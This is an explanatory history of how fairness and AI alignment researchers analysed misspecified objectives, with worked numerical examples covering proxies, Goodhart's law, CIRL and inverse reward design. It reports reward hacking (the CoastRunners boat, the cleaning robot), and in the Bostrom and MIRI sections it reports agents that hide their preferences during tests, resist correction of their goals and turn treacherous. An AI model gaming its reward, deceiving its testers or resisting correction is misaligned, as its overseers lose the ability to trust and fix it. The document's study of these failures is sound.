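# How fairness researchers and AI alignment researchers explained objectives that miss what people want, 2014 to 2026

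## What a misspecified objective is, and who studied it

A misspecified objective is a formal goal for a machine-learning system that differs from what the people concerned want from it. Such goals are common because a computer can only optimise something it can calculate. A hospital wants to help its sickest patients and an employer wants to hire people who will do the job well, but neither aim can be written directly as a formula. Engineers therefore pick a quantity they can count, such as past spending or past hiring decisions, and train the system on that. When that quantity doesn't match the original aim, the system can score very well and still do harm.

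From about 2014, two groups of researchers built theories of this gap. One group studied systems already used in areas such as hiring, policing and medicine, and asked whether they discriminated and whether anyone could explain or answer for their decisions. This field is called fairness, accountability and transparency, or more loosely AI ethics. The other group asked how to make increasingly capable AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, a field called AI alignment or AI safety. For short, the two groups are the "fairness community" and the "alignment community".

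### Objectives, labels and rewards

The most common form of machine learning uses examples that each come with an answer, called a label. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) describe in *AI Development for the Public Interest* how engineers train a model on labelled examples and then measure how accurately it labels new ones. The labels record a quantity called the target variable, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or how much a patient's care cost in the following year. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are close to the labels.

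The objective function defines "close". Rudner and Toner (2021) describe it in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* as a mathematical expression that takes large values when the model performs badly and small values when it performs well, so that training means making small changes to the parameters to lower the value. In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called an agent, takes a sequence of actions instead of giving single answers. Its objective is a reward function, a rule that scores the agent's behaviour, and training pushes the score up.

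People specify what they want at different points, depending on how a system learns. The designer of a reward function writes down directly what counts as good behaviour. When a system learns from labelled examples, the error measure may be standard while the labels record the wrong thing, in which case the mistake is in the choice of target variable.

In both settings the designer usually relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Rudner and Toner give the example of a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, so the tool favoured applicants who resembled them. After several months, the engineers discovered that it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". Rudner and Toner put this tool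 in the same category as an agent in a boat-racing video game, which earned more points by circling endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, than by finishing the race.

In Rudner and Toner's terms, these cases all involve a gap between the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants, and the design specification, which is the proxy built into the system. The gap often first shows in the revealed specification, which is what the system does once it is running. This scheme takes the designer's wishes as its standard, and Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. The job applicants may also want something that Amazon does not. The two communities would later disagree about whose wishes should set the standard.

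### A clinic and a provider

A proxy can fail in more than one way, and two invented cases with small numbers show the difference.

For example, a clinic might have two places on a care programme and six patients, three from group A and three from group B. The clinic wants to choose by medical need, which it cannot observe. It has a proxy that equals need in group A but is 3 points too low in group B, perhaps because people in group B have had less access to doctors and so have less in their medical records.

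| Patient | True need | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 9 |
| A2 | 6 | 6 |
| A3 | 3 | 3 |
| B1 | 8 | 5 |
| B2 | 7 | 4 |
| B3 | 4 | 1 |

If the clinic could choose by need, it would take A1 and B1, whose total need is 17. It chooses by the proxy instead, so it takes A1 and A2, whose total need is 15, and turns away two people sicker than A2.

If the clinic trains a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, the model will predict 9, 6 and 3 for group A and 5, 4 and 1 for group B, and the clinic will choose the same two patients as before. A test on new patients would not expose the problem, because their labels would have the same flaw. A less accurate model might even do better by luck. If it predicted 4.5 for A2 and matched the proxy for everyone else, the second place would go to B1. The harm comes from an error that differs between the groups, which is known as label choice bias. If the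 proxy had been 3 too low for all six patients, the ranking would have been right. To find the bias, someone has to learn about patients' need from a source other than the proxy. Researchers later documented this pattern in an American health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their illness.

The other case concerns a health-care provider with 10 hours to divide between treatment (*t* hours) and billing (*b* hours). Patients benefit only from treatment, so the true value of the day's work is *t*. The payer cannot see treatment directly and scores the provider by a proxy, *t* + 2*b*. Because *t* = 10 − *b*, the proxy equals 10 + *b*, so each hour moved from treatment to billing raises the proxy by one and lowers the true value by one. Both are 10 when the provider does no billing, but 10 hours of billing raises the proxy to 20 and reduces the true value to zero.

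The same formula can do more or less harm depending on how widely the provider searches. A provider who considers only small departures from habit, up to 2 hours of billing, will choose 2 hours and lose a fifth of the value. If the provider considers every possible split, they will choose one in which they treat nobody.

Past data may not give warning either. Suppose the payer adopted the proxy after looking at providers who each spent one hour on billing and worked 6, 8 or 10 hours in all. Their true values were 5, 7 and 9 and their proxy scores were 7, 9 and 11, so the two were perfectly correlated. The correlation held because no provider yet had a reason to change the time they spent on billing.

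Fairness research began from failures like the clinic's, where the error is in the records before anyone optimises anything, it harms an identifiable group, and the loss stays at 2 however good the model becomes. Alignment research began from failures like the provider's, which can occur without any groups and do more damage as the search becomes more powerful. Alignment researchers later stated this relation in theorems. Both problems can occur together, as they would if the clinic's doctors learned which entries in a patient's record win places and began to write more of them.

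### Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

Social scientists had described much of this by the mid-1970s. The management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* in 1975 and revised it twenty years later. Kerr (1995) starts from the premise that people find out which activities earn rewards and then do those, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Yet many organisations reward the behaviour they hope to discourage. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but promote people for publications.

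Kerr describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were paid too little but mostly kept quiet when they were paid too much, and new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" This case shows both of the failures above. The measure was lopsided from the start, like the clinic's proxy, because it caught only underpayments. Staff then shifted towards overpaying, much as the provider shifted hours into billing.

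The causes Kerr lists include managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards and their attention to whatever parts of a job are easiest to see. He also lists hypocrisy, because the people in charge are sometimes getting just what they want, whatever they say in public. An outsider who diagnoses misspecification by comparing a system's objective with its owner's stated aim may therefore be comparing it with the wrong aim.

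Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, came to the subject through monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. There are several measures of that quantity, and each country tended to choose the one that had kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that the banks had chosen as targets, though an oil shock and a property boom might explain some general deterioration. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control events.

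In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The remark overlaps with the Lucas critique, the economic argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy stop holding. Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target are also under pressure to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so.

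Goodhart credits the best-known version of his law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 paper *'Improving ratings'* dealt with the auditing of British universities. This version makes a stronger claim than Goodhart's own, which described only a tendency. Both versions fit the provider, whose perfect correlation vanished once money depended on it, but not the clinic, where the proxy was wrong before anyone used it.

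The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on evaluating social programmes, proposed two laws he called pessimistic: the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The second law goes beyond Goodhart's remark, which was about a statistical relationship and not about damage to the economy.

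Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. Where officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that they had achieved the agreed goal, which was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought tests could be good indicators of achievement under ordinary teaching, but that they lost this value when scores became the goal.

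The people in these examples all understand the scheme and have something to gain from it, but neither condition is necessary. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi that received fish for handing in rubbish, and began hiding the rubbish and tearing off small pieces to get more fish. A training algorithm can produce the same result without any motive, because it selects the behaviour that scores highest, even if that behaviour is billing without providing treatment.

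### The two communities

The fairness community dates fairly clearly from 12 December 2014, when Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Montreal. In their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014), Hardt and Barocas took up a White House report on big data, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. They asked how a classifier could be both accurate and free of discriminatory bias, and which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who attended, wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that she was excited that such a workshop had happened at all.

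A full conference, named FAT*, followed on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. According to ACM FAccT, the organisers expected more than 450 people and wanted to bring computer scientists together with lawyers and social scientists. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, in 2019. It changed its name from FAT* to FAccT in January 2020, according to its by-laws (FAccT, 2023). Andrus and colleagues give a different history, placing the first workshop at a different conference, ICML, and the founding of FAccT in 2017.

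Researchers who wanted people to be able to follow a model's reasoning held their own workshops. One on human interpretability met at ICML in New York in June 2016, and NIPS (2016) listed another for that December, on interpretable machine learning for complex systems. By 2017, IJCAI had a workshop on explainable AI. Its organisers asked researchers to send in related papers, and *Explainable AI* (2017) used the resulting list of 23 articles as a sample of the field. The explainability and fairness circles overlapped from early on. Hanna Wallach spoke at the 2014 fairness workshop and published the talk as *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, and the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) list her as an invited speaker.

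Alignment research developed at institutes and laboratories. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace its origins to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Both institutes were older than the FAT/ML workshop. Andrus and colleagues describe two later organisations, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, as safety-oriented laboratories. They observed that the field still had no independent conference in 2021 and relied on workshops and panels at the large AI conferences.

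The two labels are simplifications, since many of the people in this history do not belong wholly to either community. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by whether they used the vocabulary of safety, of ethics or of both. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent came out as mixed. The test is generous, because a single keyword from the other side is enough to make an author mixed. The same study also found that most co-authorship stayed within one community.

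## Two starting points: superintelligent optimisers and discriminatory target variables, 2014 to 2016

### A goal that leaves things out

The alignment argument reached a wide public in 2014 through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which considers machines that outperform the best human minds in almost every field. One chapter covers "malignant" failures, which end in human extinction. According to *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom calls one of them perverse instantiation. The machine does what its makers asked, but the easiest way to do it is destructive, which they did not foresee. A machine asked to make people smile might act directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry.

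Bostrom accepts that such a clever machine would know what its makers meant, but says its goal would still be the smile. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares this to how people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, describes a hypothetical machine whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money, so it looks better as it becomes more capable. Once it can implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, it switches to doing that because it achieves the goal more fully. Bostrom calls this change in behaviour a treacherous turn. If he is right that this could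 happen, years of good behaviour by a weaker machine would be poor evidence that its goal was sound.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the argument more general in a November 2014 comment on the website Edge. In a passage that Soares quotes, Russell wrote that when an objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables that describe a situation, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables.

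For example, a factory might draw water from a river that carries 10 units a day. Its output equals the water it pumps, *w*, and the river keeps 10 − *w*. If the objective counts only output, the best value of *w* is 10 and the river runs dry. This happens because higher output leaves less water in the river, not because the objective rewards draining it. The objective also omits the colour of the factory's doors, but maximising output doesn't push the colour to an extreme because it has no effect on output.

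As with the health-care provider's billing, the damage depends on how far the optimiser pushes. An owner who wanted only 3 units of output would leave 7 in the river. A later Alignment Forum post, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, similarly argues that Russell's claim is likely to hold when optimisation takes the counted variables to unusual values, but less obviously when they need only reach plausible ones. Bostrom doubted that modest targets would be safe, because an agent asked for ten paperclips can always do more to make sure there really are ten, so it may never have a reason to stop.

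Soares connected Russell's remark with perverse instantiation and explained both geometrically. His example was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then build a machine to bring about as much of what it recognised as happiness as possible. Soares imagines a space with three dimensions: the number of happy-looking, human-shaped objects, their size and their moral worth. In ordinary experience, nearly all such objects are people about two metres tall, so counting them seems a reasonable measure. But the highest counts lie in a corner of the space where the objects are tiny, cheap animatronic figures. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw in his proposal.

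Soares argues that adding prohibitions does not help much, because each one rules out only one method and the machine continues to maximise the count. If the designer requires real humans, the machine might drug them, and if the designer forbids drugs, it might stimulate their brains directly.

One reader in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion disagreed, arguing that anyone who can specify "make ten paperclips" should also be able to specify that the world must otherwise go on as usual. Soares would presumably answer that "as usual" covers almost everything people value, and that omitting one part could ruin the rest. But he takes that claim, known as the fragility of value, from Yudkowsky without defending it.

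### MIRI's agenda and the role of capability

In December 2014, MIRI announced a technical research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). It uses "aligned" narrowly, to describe a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda concerns the reliability of agents, including decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. MIRI therefore saw misspecified objectives as only part of the problem.

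They proposed having the machine learn its goals. Nobody can write a rule that identifies cats in images, but engineers can train a system to do it, and perhaps they could also train one to rate outcomes. The difficulty then lies in choosing the training data. If the examples label happy people "good" and suffering people "bad", the simplest rule that fits may again favour animatronic figures, because no example labels one "bad". Soares wanted a system that would notice such gaps and ask about them, but he feared that it might spend its first week asking about details such as wind patterns, and ask whether brains matter only long after the programmers had lost interest.

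Some of this argument applies to simple systems. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The algorithm would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that people thought relevant. Soares also retells a "classic parable" about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The parable is weaker evidence than the experiment, but a system doesn't need great intelligence to make the mistake it describes.

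Other steps do depend on capability. Soares and Fallenstein argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and that an agent has reason to prevent changes to its goals. But an agent can act on these incentives only if it can predict what its operators will do and find a way to stop them. To hide its preferences during tests, it must recognise that people are observing it. The final catastrophe can happen only if the agent is powerful enough to defeat any attempt to correct it, whereas programmers in 2014 could switch a system off and edit its code.

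A real circuit supported the claim that a search can exploit something its designers overlooked, but only reasoning supported the claims about resistance, deception and extinction. Russell thought the practical problem could arise before superintelligent machines existed. In his Edge comment, he wrote that even relatively unintelligent systems working among people would need their values aligned.

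### How to define a good employee

Barocas, who had co-organised the first FAT/ML workshop, developed the other argument with the lawyer Andrew Selbst. A draft was public by October 2014, when *Big Data’s Disparate Impact* (2014), a post on O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, summarised its main conclusion that American anti-discrimination law was not equipped to deal with unintentional discrimination by data-driven models. In July 2015 Barocas and Selbst took the argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination. Their article appeared in the *California Law Review* in 2016.

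In their main example, Barocas and Selbst (2015) describe an employer who wants to hire good employees. They explain in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* that a computer can search for traits that distinguish good employees from others only after someone has defined "good" as a measurable property. There are usually many ways to define it, and reasonable people will disagree about them. Passi and Barocas (2019) later wrote in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that an employer who wants personable sales staff, for instance, may settle for predicting sales figures because they are easier to monitor.

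Suppose a shop has 60 jobs and receives applications from 100 men and 100 women. A model that predicts sales might choose 30 men and 30 women. A model that predicts who will stay for two years might choose 40 men and 20 women, perhaps because the shop's shifts had driven out more women in the past. Both aims make commercial sense, and a manager could choose between them without thinking about sex. The result also depends on the class labels, the categories that divide the target variable. If a "good" employee meant one who stayed for six months instead of two years, the model might choose a different group.

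Discrimination can also enter through the training examples. If managers have undervalued their disabled workers, a model will learn that similar applicants perform badly, because it has only the managers' judgments to learn from. If a company has hired few older people, it will have few examples of what makes an older employee successful, and the model may miss those qualities.

The choice of features, the details a model receives about each person, causes a subtler problem. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may reveal little about job skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates, so employers are more likely to overlook able people among them. Better information might correct the mistake, but unlike the university's name, it costs money, so an employer can have a sound financial reason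 to keep judging some groups less accurately than others.

Barocas and Selbst use "proxy" to mean a feature that predicts what the employer wants and also correlates with membership of a protected group, rather than a stand-in for the goal. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was among the best predictors of whether employees would leave. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also indicate race, and Evolv removed it from consideration. The objection is that even if the prediction were accurate and the target exactly what the employer intended, selecting on distance would carry the effects of housing segregation into hiring.

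Employers could deliberately use such correlations to hide prejudice, which Barocas and Selbst called masking. They thought masking deserved less attention than unintentional discrimination, which was likely to be more common and easier to overlook. They also reasoned that intentional discrimination was already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from an expensive model.

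### Why the law shaped the question

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment claims concern intentional discrimination, and disparate impact claims concern practices that harm a protected group more than others, whatever the motive. Barocas and Selbst concentrated on disparate impact because they were interested in models that discriminated without anyone intending it.

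A claim of this kind begins with evidence of unequal outcomes. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, and the person suing can reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Because the defence depends on job-relatedness, a court should ask whether the target variable, the trait the model predicts, matters for the job before it asks whether the model is accurate. An employer could therefore be liable for careless "problem specification". In the shop's case, the sales model might be the less discriminatory alternative if it met the shop's needs equally well.

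Federal guidelines also require employers to validate selection procedures that have a disparate impact. An employer who predicts job performance directly must show that the predictions correlate with important parts of the work. An employer who predicts a trait such as honesty must establish construct validity by showing that the procedure measures honesty and that honesty matters for the job. Fairness researchers later applied the idea of construct validity well beyond hiring.

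The same doctrine is much weaker against an accurate model. If the model predicts a legitimate, job-related trait, a court may well accept it even when far fewer members of one group qualify. Barocas and Selbst saw this as a problem with the law as well as the technology. In the abstract of *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), they described a tension between anticlassification, the view that the law should stop decision-makers from classifying people by traits such as race, and antisubordination, the view that it should undo the inferior position of disadvantaged groups. They concluded that solving the problem would require completely re-examining what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean.

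### Comparing the two accounts

| | Bostrom, Russell and MIRI | Barocas and Selbst |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined failure | A powerful system satisfies its stated goal by destructive means | A model gives some groups fewer opportunities |
| Victim | Humanity, including the system's owners | Members of legally protected groups |
| Evidence | Thought experiments, theory and a few small technical cases | Data-mining practice, hiring tools and case law |
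| Presumed fault | The goal omits something people value | Someone chose a poor target or poor data, or society is already unequal |

Barocas and Selbst had more evidence than Bostrom, but the difference was smaller than it may look. They could point to a long history of discrimination by employers and to tools already on sale, but most of their examples were hypothetical too. In the Evolv case, the company had removed the troubling factor. Barocas and Selbst's testimony did not measure how many people a particular model had wrongly rejected. However, they were warning that a new technology could cause a familiar harm, while Bostrom was predicting an unprecedented harm from a technology that did not exist.

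The two accounts involve different victims, so the remedies differ too. An owner whose machine threatens everyone has a strong reason to correct its goal, provided the owner understands the danger. An employer may lose little when a model overlooks good applicants from a minority group, so the pressure to correct it has to come from regulators, courts or the applicants themselves. This may explain why the account of superintelligent optimisers led to research on agent design, while the account of discriminatory target variables led to a hearing before a federal commission. Soares recognised that a machine obedient to a tiny group would be a serious moral hazard, but he left the question of whose interests should count largely to philosophers.

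### The first dismissals

Russell's comment was part of an argument on Edge that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had begun that month by attacking warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, describes belief in superintelligence as a kind of religion that serves a technical elite. He argues that talk of autonomous machines hides the people whose work makes the machines function, such as translators, who receive no payment when their texts are used to train translation software. He also thinks such talk diverts attention from physical danger. If cheap drones start killing people, he says, society has to control the drones whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm are directing them.

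Four days later, MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) replied to Lanier and several other participants. It rejected the drone argument, comparing it to the idea that humans rule the planet because of their limbs and not their intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected that fears of machine takeover project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. MIRI agreed that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, but argued that power would be useful for almost any goal, even calculating digits of pi. This answers Pinker's objection about motives but leaves open whether engineers would ever build a machine that pursued one goal without limit.

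In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might arise one day, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet. MIRI had addressed much the same point in its Edge reply. It expected the safety problem to need several decades of preparation, so its case held even if superintelligence was more than a decade or two away. Soares and Fallenstein thought they had already found questions that researchers could make progress on. They therefore disagreed with Ng mainly about whether anyone could do useful work before knowing what the machines would look like, rather than about when the machines would arrive.

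Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft who studied the social effects of data systems, made a different objection in the *New York Times* in June 2016. In "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", she called anxiety about superintelligence a distraction from discrimination that was already happening. Her examples included photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas and the criminal risk scores that would soon cause a much larger dispute. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, who might see a future machine as their greatest threat, but that AI was already a threat to people who faced bias.

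Crawford's argument was about who received attention, and it would have force even if Bostrom were right about optimisers. MIRI had also complained of neglect in its Edge reply, saying that only a handful of people worked on the safety of advanced AI. The month after Crawford's essay, MIRI announced in *New paper* (2016) that its researchers would spend about half their time on a second agenda, on advanced systems that used machine learning, the technology she was writing about. One of the agenda's two main technical obstacles was choosing the right objective function.

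## Learning the objective versus constraining it, 2016 to 2018

A month before MIRI announced its second agenda, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems in ordinary machine learning. They thought that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and chose problems that engineers could already study by experiment. Over the next two years, alignment researchers mostly tried to have machines learn what people want instead of following a written goal, while fairness researchers mostly kept the goal and limited how a model's errors could be distributed across groups.

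### The cleaning robot and the boat

Amodei and colleagues describe an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. Sometimes the objective is right, but the system learns it badly or checking it often takes too many resources. In other cases the objective itself is wrong, and the harm would remain even if the system learned perfectly from unlimited data. They name two ways an objective can be wrong and illustrate both with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

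A negative side effect occurs when the objective covers one task and ignores the rest of the environment. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path while still delivering the box. In reward hacking, an easy solution scores well but defeats the purpose of the task. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess may close its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans may make more of them. Amodei and colleagues list Goodhart's law among the causes of reward hacking. A designer might notice that offices get cleaner when the robot uses more bleach, reward it for using bleach, and then find it pouring the bleach down the drain.

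A penalty for breaking the vase has the same weakness as the prohibitions that Soares criticised, so Amodei and colleagues considered general penalties for changing the environment, and found faults in each version. If the robot must keep the room close to its starting state, it has a reason to stop people from changing the room too. The penalty could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That avoids the problem, but suddenly standing still can be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. A penalty on the robot's power to affect its surroundings might lead it to destroy a vase, because that removes the option of breaking it later.

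"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions fairness twice. The introduction lists it among the public concerns about AI and strongly supports work on it, but says the paper will discuss "another class of problem". Near the end, a list of related topics includes how to prevent machine-learning systems from discriminating, which the paper describes as likely to overlap fruitfully with its own topics. Yet a hiring model that rejects good applicants because someone chose a careless target variable would fit the paper's definition of an accident quite well. The paper separated the two topics more because researchers already studied them separately than because the failures come about differently. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later compared the paper's vocabulary with real incidents and argued for a broader vocabulary.

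Six months later, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a boat-racing agent that became the standard example of reward hacking. Most people who play the game, CoastRunners, understand that they should finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing ability and put the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players, so anyone who saw only the score would have thought it raced very well.

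DeepMind (2020) described the targets as a shaping reward, meaning points an agent earns on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Such points can change which behaviour is best unless they have a particular mathematical form. Roughly, the agent must lose as much by going back as it gained by going forward, so that a full circle earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners did not have this form, because the agent earned more points with every circle.

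OpenAI suggested that the agent could learn from human demonstrations, from human feedback, or from many similar games that would give it a "common sense" idea of racing. It warned that the last method could also go wrong, because an agent trained on many games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as minor in a setting where it was dangerous.

### A game between a human and a robot

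Researchers at Berkeley, including Russell, had already begun to work out how a machine could learn its objective from a person. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell and Andrew Ng had formulated in 2000. This method infers the reward function that would explain someone's behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in standard inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the person's reward function and try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead of its own. Second, the method assumes the person is acting efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee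 is.

They therefore described the problem as a two-player game. At each step the human and the robot both choose an action and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the two actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities by watching the human. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although no rule requires either.

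In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so an efficient worker would make two staples. A robot that expects efficient work would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It would act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot will conclude that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own work but gains 4.1 from the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and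 colleagues calculate that the human should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although an efficient worker would do so only at exactly 0.5.

They also proved that the robot can act optimally if it knows only the current state of the world and its current beliefs about θ, without remembering the history of the game. In an experiment with a simulated robot on a grid, they drew 500 random reward functions and compared efficient demonstrations with demonstrations designed to teach. The robot did better on all their measures after the teaching demonstrations. An algorithm played the human, so the experiment did not test how well people teach.

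Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Kerr's article on misplaced rewards, but they argue that machines, unlike Kerr's employees, have no desires of their own, so misalignment arises entirely because the machine lacks information about what its principal, the person it works for, wants. This is plausible for one person with settled wishes, but if several people want incompatible things, exact information about all their wishes could still leave open what a robot should do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group with competing objectives as an interesting extension.

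Solving the game took a lot of computation even for small problems. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human was perfectly rational. The human's best strategy still involved teaching in their larger problems.

### A stated reward as evidence

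Engineers usually write down a reward function, and the Berkeley group next asked how a robot should interpret it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. The designer wrote it with certain situations in mind, so the robot should trust it in similar situations and be cautious elsewhere.

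In their example, a robot has to reach a target. Alice expects the terrain to be only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never thought about. If it follows her reward literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

The inference works backwards from Alice's choice. Let *r* be a reward she might really have in mind and *s* the reward she states. *V*(*r*, *s*) is the value, judged by *r*, of what the robot does in the training environment when it follows *s*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to state a reward that leads to good behaviour during training:

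P(*s* | *r*) = exp(β*V*(*r*, *s*)) ÷ Σ exp(β*V*(*r*, *s*′))

The sum runs over every reward *s*′ that Alice could have stated, and β measures how good the robot assumes she is at designing rewards. If β is zero, her choice is random and tells the robot nothing. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about what she really wants:

P(*r* | *s*) ∝ P(*s* | *r*) × P(*r*)

For example, the training yard might have a route of five steps, three of them on grass, and a route of six steps on dirt. Each step costs one point. Alice can state a reward that penalises grass or one that ignores it. She penalises it, so the robot takes the dirt route. If each step on grass really costs her another point, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8. With β set to 1, there is an 88 per cent chance that she would state the penalty. If grass is harmless, the dirt route is still worth −6 but the grass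 route is worth −5, and the chance is 27 per cent. If the robot initially considered both possibilities equally likely, it should now be 77 per cent confident that she minds about grass.

The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation. Suppose a square of lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10 points to Alice, and the robot starts by giving each value a one-third chance. No route in the yard crosses lava, so Alice would be equally likely to state the same reward whichever value was true. The robot therefore still gives each value a one-third chance, even though the stated reward gives lava a value of zero.

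After training, the robot might have to choose between five steps that include one square of lava and eight steps on dirt. Under the stated reward, the lava route scores −5 and the dirt route −8, so the robot would cross the lava. Averaging over the robot's beliefs leads to the same choice, because the possible values of lava average to zero. Uncertainty doesn't help the robot unless it also plans cautiously, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it judge each route by the worst value it considers plausible. The lava route then scores −15 and the dirt route still scores −8, so the robot takes the dirt route.

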